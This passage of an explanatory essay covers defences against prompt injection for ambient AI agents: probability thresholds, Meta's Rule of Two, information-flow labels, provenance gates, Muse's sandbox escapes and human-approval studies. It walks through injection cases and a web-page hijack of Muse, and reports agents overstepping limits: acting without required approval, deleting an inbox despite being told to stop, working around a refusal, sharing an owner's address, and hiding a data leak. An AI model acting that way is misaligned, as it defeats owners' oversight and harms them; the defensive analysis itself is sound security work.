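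The theorem also doesn't imply that attacks will usually succeed. An agent that refused every refund it couldn't verify would never fall for this attack, but it would also refuse the genuine ones among them. Genuine and spoofed approvals may also differ greatly in frequency. If 98 of every 100 such approvals are real, an agent that always acts will be wrong twice in 100 cases. The threshold then determines whether two errors are acceptable, and for a small refund they may be. "Always" is justified as a description of the trade-off for agents that act on claims they can't verify, not as a prediction of how often any particular product will fail.

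*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant and Lohani, 2026) argues for a different impossibility result, that a model can't perfectly recover which text came from a trusted source if it processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. That limit applies to one broad class of designs, and enforcing a separation between the two kinds of text could avoid it. The refund problem would remain even then, because an agent can be certain that a stranger wrote a sentence without knowing whether the sentence is true.

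### What too much suspicion costs

A suspicious agent can also make mistakes by rejecting legitimate messages. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen injection detectors on harmless results from agents' tools, such as a message confirming a new password. Some detectors flagged almost nothing, but two popular ones flagged about 30% of the harmless results in one benchmark, which would have stopped 60% and 69% of the tasks. The best detector caught 82% of the injections in that benchmark with a false alarm rate of 1%.

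Even that performance would produce mostly false alarms in a normal inbox. If one item in 1,000 contained an injection, only about 8% of the detector's alarms would be correct. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that more than half of the false alarms it examined involved harmless technical instructions or discussion of security, and that the detector missed attacks that looked like ordinary scheduling.

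Models can also discard content without flagging it. Hermon and colleagues placed instruction-like text in tool results that the task required the model to treat as information. In 252 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never carried out the unwanted action, but they left the text out in 47%, 33% and 27% of cases respectively. An owner whose agent did this might never hear that the school had asked parents to collect their children early.

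An agent should use a much lower threshold for alarms, because waking the owner for nothing does far less harm than missing a fire. If L, the annoyance of being woken for nothing, is 10, and B, the value of getting out of a burning house, is 500, the threshold for waking the owner is 10/510, or about 2%. Staying silent because the alarm was probably false would be a serious mistake. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because delay can be fatal. A home agent that applied the door's 99% threshold to every event would fail to report most of the emergencies it was meant to catch.

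An attacker may want an agent to distrust genuine messages. Deception can create distrust where trust is warranted, as *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) points out, and can weaken people's belief in alerts. In *ClawSafety* (2026), agents abandoned correct information after reading that it was compromised. Training an agent to be more suspicious could make this attack easier, because the agent would already be inclined to discard what it reads.

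The decision rule also covers messages that tell the agent to ignore an event, if the agent treats ignoring as an action that can do harm. Suppose a text says that tonight's smoke alarm is only a test. Believing the text if it is true spares the owner a disturbed night, which avoids 10 units of harm, but believing it if it is false could do 500. The agent should therefore be at least 98% sure that the text is true before it keeps quiet, although a 2% chance of a real fire was enough to justify acting on the alarm. Wrongly ignoring an event is also harder to discover than wrongly acting on one. A payment appears on a statement, but a dismissed event leaves no trace unless the agent keeps a list of what it ignored.

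## Which limits can be enforced outside the model?

A bank's daily transfer limit applies even when a customer has fallen for a fraud. Ordinary software can put similar limits on an ambient agent, and they hold even if a hostile email has completely misled the model. A probability threshold may fail in that case if the model supplies the probability. Several companies and researchers therefore argue that the final check before a consequential action (one whose effects reach outside the agent's workspace, persist or are hard to undo) should not depend on the model's judgement.

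### Why the model shouldn't have the last word

The model reads the owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and can mistake one for the other. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says that modern models resist obvious attacks well, but that "the agent only has to be wrong once". Telling a model to distrust emails makes known attacks less likely to succeed, but a new attack may still work.

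Labelling the untrusted text doesn't solve this if the model decides what to do about the label. Maloyan and Namiot cite research in which attackers who adapted to such in-context defences succeeded at least 90% of the time in twelve settings. Those attackers were trying to make models break their own safety rules, so the research is only indirect evidence about source labels. But Maloyan and Namiot's own small trial of OpenClaw's warning, described earlier, also suggests that labels don't solve the problem.

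A check is also more secure if it runs where the agent can't change it. Ash, the OpenClaw agent that obeyed an impostor, could rewrite its own instructions, so any rule stored there depended on Ash's judgement. Microsoft describes a control within the agent's reach as "just one tool call away from being bypassed". Anthropic applies the same reasoning to passwords. If a password never enters the closed-off environment where the agent runs, neither an attacker, the user nor the model can leak it from there.

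### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this argument into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person's approval.

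Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The theft requires all three properties, so removing any one of them prevents it. Each option also costs the owner something:

| What the inbox agent gives up | What it can still do | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Read and answer mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from everyone else |
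| Private data | Read and send mail in an account that holds nothing sensitive | Help that draws on past correspondence or the calendar |
| Free communication | Read everything, and send mail to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Time spent checking drafts |

The last option suits a personal assistant best, since reading and summarising mail is much of the job. The first option also relies on knowing who sent each message, and a thief who controls a close friend's account would count as a trusted sender.

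Ambient agents tend to need all three properties. A stranger's message can start the work, the work uses the owner's accounts, and the owner wants it done without having to ask. When a dot seeks a refund for a television, it reads a shop's website, uses the owner's purchase history and files a request. A home agent can have all three without holding any private data, because a door lock is a sensitive system and unlocking it changes something.

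Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule when asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether oversight agents could supervise these processes instead of a person. The final check would then depend on a model again, although a message that misleads the first model might not mislead a separate one.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the order of the work. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private data. An agent looking for cheaper internet service could collect offers, go offline, read the owner's contract and prepare a recommendation. It couldn't then switch providers itself, but many owners would want to make that decision themselves.

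Long-term memory makes the rule harder to apply. Starting a new session clears a stranger's email from the context, but the agent can still read a note it saved about the email. In the *ZoneClaw* trials, content saved in one session caused harm in another. Developers should therefore treat such a note as untrusted input whenever the agent reads it, which requires recording where the note came from.

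### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching labels to data and updating them as the data moves. In May 2026, Microsoft released one such system, FIDES, as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

Microsoft gives each piece of content two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or, for the most sensitive data, user identity. A developer writes the labelling rule once for each source. For example, a tool that fetches reports from a public website can label every report untrusted and public, because anyone can write or read them.

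The labels then spread. When a tool combines several pieces of content, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind:

trusted + untrusted → untrusted
public + private → private

The same rule covers everything the model has read during a run (one continuous piece of work). Each tool has a list of labels it accepts, and the software checks the current labels against that list before every call.

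In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports for a public software project, and one report contains a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. If the model obeys, the software lets it open the file but then treats the run as private, because the file is private. The tool that posts public comments accepts only public content, so the software blocks the comment. If the report had told the agent to alter a file instead, the integrity label would have stopped it, because the file-writing tool cannot run once the model has read untrusted content. Neither block requires the model to notice the attack. A developer can also have the software ask a person about a blocked action instead of refusing it.

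By default, FIDES goes further and hides untrusted text from the main model, which sees only a reference number and can't obey instructions it doesn't see. A second model, with no tools, reads the text and answers questions about it, and the software labels those answers untrusted as well. However, this requires extra model calls, and the main model has to work from answers that may omit something important.

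The labels help only with sources that developers remember to label. FIDES currently treats anything without a label as trusted and public, which is a dangerous default for an agent that connects to new services over time. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, though agents would stop working more often until developers had labelled everything.

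### When almost everything is untrusted

The main objection to strict rules is that an ambient agent reads hardly anything else. Under FIDES, one untrusted email makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it from the context. Suppose nine in ten items come from trusted sources and the agent reads ten of them, chosen independently, before it acts. The chance that all ten are trusted is:

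0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

For twenty items it is about 12%. An agent that processed a morning's mail in one run would usually lose access to its most useful tools early.

Starting a new run for each event would keep a newsletter from affecting how the agent handles an email from the owner's dentist. But the dentist's email is untrusted too, and the owner wants the agent to move the appointment based on it. Tracking inputs more carefully can't remove this conflict. Either the owner authorizes the dentist in advance to move appointments, or somebody approves the change, or the agent doesn't make it.

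Microsoft is considering narrower labels that apply to single messages, and labels that fade as the software condenses older parts of the context. Narrower labels could help a great deal, but fading labels seem risky because an agent's summary can already make a stranger's claim look like a fact.

Microsoft's announcement gives no figures for how many attacks FIDES stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks. There is some evidence of the drawbacks of an older system, CaMeL. It uses two models, works out from the owner's request which steps the agent should take and where each piece of data may go, and checks the permissions attached to the data before each step. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers acknowledge it adds substantial overhead, and that it completed 0% of open-ended tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark.

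That result is weak evidence about routine tasks. If an owner asks an agent to pay the electricity company's monthly bill up to $150, software can set the steps before the agent opens the bill, and the agent needs to take only the amount from it. But nobody can plan the steps in advance for "deal with my invoices", because they depend on what the invoices contain. Ambient agents often have standing instructions like this, so CaMeL's failure on open-ended tasks is a serious limitation for them.

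Sequeira and Iqbal propose a less rigid system that learns from an agent's past legitimate work. It first compares a proposed action with patterns in that work, including where each detail of the action came from. Forwarding an email and then deleting it, for example, would be unusual for many email agents. If the pattern is ambiguous, the system checks whether sensitive details, such as a recipient's address, are on an approved list and come from a trusted source. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

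On two benchmarks, this system blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. On a larger benchmark that the researchers built, it blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 96.4% of the agent's usefulness. These are good results, but if the system also blocked 4.9% of an owner's legitimate tasks, it would stop about two a day for an agent that handled 40.

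The system could make repeated attacks much less likely to succeed. In Gray Swan's competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the system blocked 94.3% of those successes, the success rate would fall to about 0.03%. Over 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to about 5.5%. This calculation combines results from different tests and assumes that attackers wouldn't adapt to the defence, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

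The system also isn't entirely outside the model, because the agent reports where the details of each action came from and a second model decides the hardest cases. Sequeira and Iqbal designed it for agents with a specific job rather than general assistants, whose legitimate behaviour is more varied and presumably harder to learn.

### An emailed invoice at the provenance gate

The provenance gate that Maloyan and Namiot propose is stricter. Provenance is the record of which sources contributed to a piece of content or a proposed action. They designed the gate for self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, to address the sleeper-channel attacks described earlier, in which a stranger's message takes effect long after it arrives.

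Each item receives a label when it arrives, naming the channel, the sender and the device. The owner decides which combinations of sender and device to trust. Anything the agent derives from several items inherits all their sources:

sources of a derived item = sources of item 1 ∪ sources of item 2 ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means "union", so the new item has every source of the items it was made from. The text of a tool call inherits the sources of everything in the model's context, including parts the model didn't use. A model therefore can't remove a stranger from the recorded sources by paraphrasing the stranger's words.

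The gate then applies a rule to each consequential action:

allow the action if (all its sources are trusted) or (the owner has approved this exact action)

It also refuses any action whose sources it can't fully list, and any change it can't match to a known type of action. Maloyan and Namiot define consequential actions broadly, to include payments, messages, scheduled jobs, new skills and most changes to files.

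Suppose a builder emails an invoice for $480, and the owner has told the agent to prepare payments for household work. The owner hasn't marked the builder as trusted.

| Step | Sources on record | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Builder | Records the source |
| The agent saves a note of the amount and account number | Owner, builder | Attaches both sources to the note |
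| A week later, the agent drafts a payment in its own workspace | Owner, builder | Allows the draft |
| The agent tries to send the payment | Owner, builder | Refuses until the owner approves |
| The owner approves $480 to the account ending 4417 | Owner, builder | Allows this payment once |
| The agent tries to pay again or use a different account | Owner, builder | Refuses, because no unused approval matches |

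The software ties an approval to one action by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of its inputs change. The inputs are the type of action, its details, its destination, the items that influenced it and the device the agent acts for. The approval contains this hash, an expiry time and a number that works only once. If somebody changed the account number on a payment after the owner approved it, the new hash would not match the one in the approval.

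With an ambient agent, an unrelated email that enters the same session while the owner is deciding could invalidate the approval, because the fingerprint includes every item that influenced the action. Software could avoid this by locking the payment details before asking the owner, or by handling each payment in a separate session.

The gate would catch the altered account number, but it might also ask for approval when a neighbour's email leads the agent to add potato salad to a shared party list. An owner who trusts more people will see fewer approval requests, but that trust covers every kind of action. If the owner trusts the plumber so that the agent can move appointments, the basic gate will also let the plumber's message unlock the back door. Maloyan and Namiot add an optional layer that restricts what each skill may do, but solving the plumber's case would also require limits on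 what each sender may request.

### What the theorem assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove that if seven assumptions hold, the gate allows a consequential action only when all its sources are trusted or the owner has freshly approved that exact action. The table explains each assumption in plain terms and gives an example of how it could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every read and write passes through the software's monitoring points | A skill acts by a route that the software doesn't monitor |
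| Labels come from an authenticated source, and the model can't change them | The channel accepts a spoofed sender |
| The software lists everything that could have influenced the action, or refuses it | An influence is missing from the list and nobody notices |
| Approvals arrive only over a hardware-protected route that the model can't write to | An attacker takes over the owner's approval device |
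| The software verifies a signature on each approval that nobody can forge | Somebody steals the signing key |
| Each approval has a unique number, and the software keeps a permanent record of used numbers | A crash erases the record, so an old approval works again |
| Different actions have different fingerprints, and the same action always has the same one | Two parts of the software describe the same payment differently |

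For an ambient agent, the second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Software can record that a message arrived under the builder's name, but the evidence for that label is often weak for emails and texts. If the software labels a forged text as coming from the bank, and the owner trusts the bank, the gate will let it through. The trust setting is the same for every channel, so if the owner trusts a sender because their email is well authenticated, the gate also trusts text messages labeled as coming from that sender.

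The first assumption takes a lot of engineering to meet. Maloyan and Namiot specify ten monitoring points and have built five of them, around the part of OpenClaw that schedules jobs. Their software blocked a scheduled job containing an attacker's web address and allowed one that came only from the owner, but it ran with stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw rather than in a live agent. They also say that the agent needs a sandbox, because the gate can't block an action that doesn't pass through it.

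Nobody has yet measured how well the complete gate resists attackers or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt. Maloyan and Namiot plan to test both, running at least 200 trials for each combination of attack and defence, plus 50 harmless tasks. The harmless tasks may matter most, because a gate that refused every action would also satisfy the theorem, which concerns only the actions the gate allows.

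### Accurate labels on false facts

A provenance label records where a claim came from, not whether it is true. If the builder is on the owner's trusted list and a thief takes over the builder's email account, an invoice sent from it with the thief's bank account number will have only trusted sources, so the gate will allow the payment without the owner's confirmation. An accurate label also would not correct the wrong price in the price-comparison newsletter.

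Labels also do little about what an agent tells its owner. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude attacks that only change the agent's answer, such as a misleading summary of an email, because there is no action to block. Meta likewise says its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's response. The request that Gemini falsely attributed to a colleague was an attack of this kind.

But provenance can show which facts need checking. If the record shows that an account number came only from one email, software can compare it with the account the owner paid last time. A match would be better evidence than the label alone, as long as the earlier number didn't come from the same attacker. The comparison can't establish that the builder did the work, so the owner would have to confirm that from their own knowledge or by looking at the new bathroom.

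### Muse's Sentinel and isolated machine

Meta's Muse is on sale and already uses limits outside the model. Muse has all three properties in the Rule of Two, so it needs supervision when it uses them together. Sheasha describes each Muse agent's cloud machine as two separate security areas. One, called the runtime cell, contains the agent, its files and its tools. The safety services run outside the cell because it is expected to handle untrusted data. The cell has its own file system and restricted access to the operating system, and even an administrator account inside it has no special powers over the rest of the machine.

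Real passwords stay outside the cell. The agent works with substitute tokens, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. A token lets the agent use a connected account without learning the password, so a hostile email can't make the agent reveal it. The email may still lead the agent to misuse the account, a risk Sentinel is meant to address.

Sentinel checks everything that leaves the machine. According to SiliconANGLE, it allows actions that a policy already permits and asks the owner about the rest. Standing policies make a background agent practical because the owner doesn't have to approve the same routine action every day. But a policy that lets the agent email a particular colleague would also allow an email prompted by a hostile invitation, unless the policy considers what led to the message.

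Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injections sometimes got past the guardrails in tests before the launch, so Meta had reason to plan for the model being deceived. But the software that contains the model has also had flaws.

Meta's engineers found vulnerabilities in Muse just before its launch on 8 September. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that at least one could have let a Muse user break out of the isolated machine and reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta began urgent repairs on 27 August, which included limiting what Muse agents could reach on its network. An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that some of the protections were "half-baked" because Meta didn't want to delay the launch. A spokesperson said that Meta was proud of its work to make Muse safe. Meta now offers up to $300,000 to anyone who demonstrates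 an escape from the isolated machine.

An outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's machine, including emails and files. Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, and was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). A warning may help people decide what to connect, but it doesn't protect an owner who has already connected everything.

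In the most serious published demonstration, in November, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract and alter a user's private conversations and saved memories without triggering an approval request. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that NebuSec then combined this with other flaws to take full control of the user's cloud machine, including the stored passwords and Sentinel. The researchers did not reach other users' machines or the shared server underneath.

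NebuSec says Muse's team fixed all the flaws before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News reported the findings on 21 November. The researchers worked in a laboratory and did not attack real users, but they don't say in their write-up whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes.

According to NebuSec, each of Muse's controls worked as designed, yet the attack succeeded from start to finish. This is a good reason to keep the final check on a different machine from the agent. Sentinel is outside the runtime cell but on the same cloud machine, so an attacker who controls the whole machine can also control Sentinel. If a separate service held the passwords and approved each outgoing action, the same attacker would have had to break into one more system. That service could have flaws too, and Meta's repairs before the launch show that the boundary around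 a machine can fail.

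## When should the agent ask its owner, and can the answer be trusted?

Many of the limits described so far rely on asking the owner. The provenance gate holds a payment until the owner approves it, and Muse's Sentinel asks about actions that no policy covers. Asking protects the owner only if it happens before the harm and the owner notices when something is wrong. In one experiment with 1,053 people, fewer than one in seven refused a dangerous command that an agent appeared to ask them to approve.

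### Notify, question or review

In the essay that defined ambient agents, Chase describes three ways for an agent to involve its owner. It can notify the owner of an event without acting on it, for example when an email contains a contract that only the owner can sign. It can ask a question when it lacks information, such as whether the owner wants to attend a conference. Or it can submit an action for review, which the owner can approve, edit or send back with comments. Chase suggests hard-coding a review for dangerous actions such as sending email.

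Chase's examples are all emails, and none is forged. The table extends the three patterns to texts and a door sensor, and to events that may be false.

| Pattern | Doubt about the event | Harm from a wrong action | Email | SMS | Door sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | High | High | A "bank" tells the owner to move savings to a new account | A text in a bank's name reports a strange card payment | The front door reportedly opens at 3 am |
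| Question | Moderate, and the owner can settle it | Moderate | A stranger claims to have met the owner and proposes lunch | A friend's name appears with a new number | The back door reportedly opens on a day when the cleaner sometimes comes |
| Review | Low | High | The owner's accountant asks for a tax return | The courier expected today asks for the gate code | The owner seems to have come home, so the agent proposes switching off the burglar alarm |

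If doubt and harm are both low, the agent can act without asking. If both are high, it should report the event without preparing an action, because a prepared action, such as a transfer that needs only a tap to send, looks as if somebody has already checked it.

A question helps only if the owner knows something the agent doesn't. For example, an owner at work can't tell whether the back door is really open, but knows whether the cleaner is due.

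### What the owner needs to see

Suppose an agent reads the email from harbour-lettings.example, the lookalike domain with the extra hyphen, and asks its owner, "Harbour Lettings needs a copy of your tenancy agreement. Shall I send it?" The agent has mistaken the stranger for the letting agency, and its question repeats the mistake but leaves out the hyphen and anything else that might have shown the owner that the email was fake.

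The owner is also likely to trust the agent's question more than the email. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that people who delegate a task to an agent shift from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done.

A sound approval request would include the file's name, the full address it is going to, a link to the email that prompted the request, and a note that the owner has never written to that address. Ordinary software should take these details from the proposed tool call and the mailbox, because a misled model may get them wrong. The owner's answer must apply only to that action, as with the single-use approvals described in the previous section.

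Even an accurate description of an action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Sending the file would break the user's instruction only because the agent put the raw rows in it several steps earlier.

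Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
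| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the effect also made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead people too. In their design, trusted software writes the statement from its own record of events, and the reviewer can open the events behind it.

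These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly an owner's approval suggests that a request is legitimate. With the short description, people were 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one (91.7/55.0). With the fullest prompt, the ratio was 3.5. In the earlier example of a housemate who wants the front door unlocked, the message had a 97.8% chance of being genuine, below the 99.0% required to unlock the door. Approval would raise that chance to 98.7% with the short description, still too low, and to 99.4% with the fullest prompt. The calculation assumes that the owner's judgement is independent of the earlier check. A real owner may do far better than volunteers judging invented scenarios, especially if the owner knows that the housemate is already indoors.

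### Who gives the answer

The owner's approval should travel over a channel that neither the sender of the incoming message nor the model can write to. This is called out-of-band confirmation. If an agent can send texts from its owner's phone, a texted "yes" may have come from the agent. If it operates the owner's browser, it may be able to click the approval button itself. A separate app that asks for a fingerprint and sends the answer straight to the software holding the action for approval would avoid both problems.

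Some agents have acted without an answer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one test of the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the owner could prevent this kind of inference only by blocking the tool.

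An instruction to ask first is even weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* covers what appears to be the same incident and reports that the researcher, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, called it a "rookie mistake".

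A refusal can also fail. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit set by those refusals. If the owner refuses to let the agent email the tenancy agreement, the agent shouldn't share the file through a link either.

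### When ChatGPT agent, dots and Muse ask

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, relied largely on the model to decide when to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI trained it to seek confirmation before actions that affect the outside world. In tests, it did so in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers that figure an underestimate because the test wrongly counted some correct behaviour as failure. The rates for critical actions were higher:

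| Critical action | How often ChatGPT agent asked first |
|---|---|
| Changing permissions, such as who can open a document | 100.0% |
| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest and don't describe the models behind dots. OpenAI presents them as a test of protection against the agent's own mistakes, so they don't measure how often the agent would ask its owner after a hostile message misled it.

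ChatGPT agent also had a Watch Mode, which came on at sensitive sites, such as banking or email sites, and paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. An ambient agent can't use this safeguard for overnight work because nobody is watching.

When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode in 2026, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser or to approve or deny its actions there. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode required approval to do so. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, since opening a mailbox is different from sending a message or making a payment. The product may also have changed in the intervening year.

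Keverenge reports that Dots need the owner's approval for purchases, and that owners can use Custom Rules to require approval for other specific actions or block them. Owners must always do sensitive tasks, such as changing a password, themselves.

In Muse, Sentinel decides whether to ask the owner and can also block an action, according to Axios. Sentinel treats reading and writing differently and grants permissions for a limited time (The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*.

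Even so, Muse gave a stranger its owner's home address in September. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, had asked it to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price, shared the address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

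Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. If Robb had allowed it to message buyers, that permission may have covered sharing both a price and a home address. The buyer was genuine, but a burglar could have asked the same question. A rule based on consequences, such as "ask before telling anyone where I live", would have caught this more reliably than a rule about sending messages.

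### How often people notice a harmful request

People who see many requests tend to stop reading them carefully, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the percentage alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from experiments that include requests people should refuse.

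| Experiment | Participants | Task | What they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Programming work with one dangerous command among the permission prompts | 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 12 requests, half of them unsafe | 45.0% of unsafe requests with the simplest prompt, 75.8% with the fullest |
| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | A simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request | About 60% of those 7 when people had to approve every action |
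| Li and colleagues | 303 people recruited online | Three tasks with a compromised agent, followed by a question about anything unusual | 8.6% of people noticed something after a one-time disclaimer, 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them |

The frequency of harmful requests probably explains some of these differences. Every other request Hossain's volunteers saw was unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one unsafe request per session. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An owner who receives one hostile request after months of harmless ones is more like the testers. However, the owner may do better than they did, because "unlock the back door" is easier to understand than a line of code and the testers had nothing of their own at risk.

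Anthropic also ran the same dangerous commands through an automatic check, which blocked 89.0% of them. People caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. This is a strong argument against relying on routine human review, although Anthropic makes the check and was explaining why it had become the default. People might also do better if they saw only the few doubtful cases. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would by default replace human approval of each action in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

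Li and colleagues studied a harder task for users, because the agent itself was deceiving them. In one scenario, a mail agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack. IT and programming specialists did slightly worse than other users, apparently because they judged the quality of the agent's work and assumed the process was sound. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, which makes its comparison between warnings less certain.

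Yan's experiment is the closest to a household agent's work, with an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Some of the agent's actions were unrequested, and these came from the agent itself rather than from an attack. One group of users reviewed every action, and another reviewed only those that a model escalated. A third group first wrote rules that assigned "allow", "ask" or "never" to four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. It then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second.

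| Unrequested action | Approved by people who reviewed every action | Approved by people who had written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but the study doesn't establish the reason. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Some approvals were sensible, since an owner may welcome a call to the airport. The result still suggests that "ask" is a poor default for anything the owner would never want, because unlike a "never" rule, it depends on the owner's attention.

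Too many prompts can also drive people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went through under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear.

Fewer, larger questions may hold people's attention better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. An owner could approve a monthly plan for household bills, with named payees and a limit for each, and hear from the agent only when a bill doesn't fit the plan. The agent must then treat a change of account number as a departure from the plan, even if the email makes it sound routine.

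### When waiting is costly

If a smoke detector goes off at night, the agent should wake everyone immediately. It can switch on the lights, sound an alarm through the speakers and phone the owner without approval. Unlocking the front door for the fire brigade is riskier, because a forged alarm would then be an easy way into the house, and locking the door again wouldn't undo a burglary. The agent would have much better grounds for unlocking it if a second detector on a separate hub also went off.

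*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests considering whether an action can be undone when deciding whether to permit it, so that actions of the same type don't all count as equally risky. The decision should take into account whether the consequences can be undone, as well as the setting the agent changed. Muse could have deleted its message to the keyboard buyer, but the buyer would still have known the address.

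A fraud alert by text also requires a fast response, and criminals often imitate such alerts. If a text in a bank's name reports a large card payment, the agent can look for the payment in the bank's app and freeze the card there without using anything in the text. Suppose freezing the card saves 300 when the alert is true and costs 10 when it is false. Freezing is then worthwhile if the probability that the alert is true exceeds 10/310, or about 3%. But someone could send false alerts repeatedly to keep the card frozen, and a frozen card costs much more when the owner is abroad. After the first false alert, the agent should require evidence from the bank's app before it freezes the card again.

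| Measure | Example | Time lost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible first step | Freeze a card | Almost none | The step does harm itself, or an attacker triggers it repeatedly |
| Delay with a notice | Hold a payment until morning | Minutes or hours | The owner doesn't see the notice in time |
| Call back on a known number | Ring the bank on the number printed on the card | Minutes, if somebody answers | An attacker controls the number |

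Delaying an action suits an unusual invoice better than a reported fire. The delay gives the owner time to cancel and contradictory evidence time to arrive, such as a message from the real builder. The notice has to reach the owner during the delay, or the agent will make the same mistake later. Chase's team found that requests were easy to lose among other Slack messages and built a separate inbox for them. An inbox like that would suit decisions that can wait, but an urgent alert should make the owner's phone ring.

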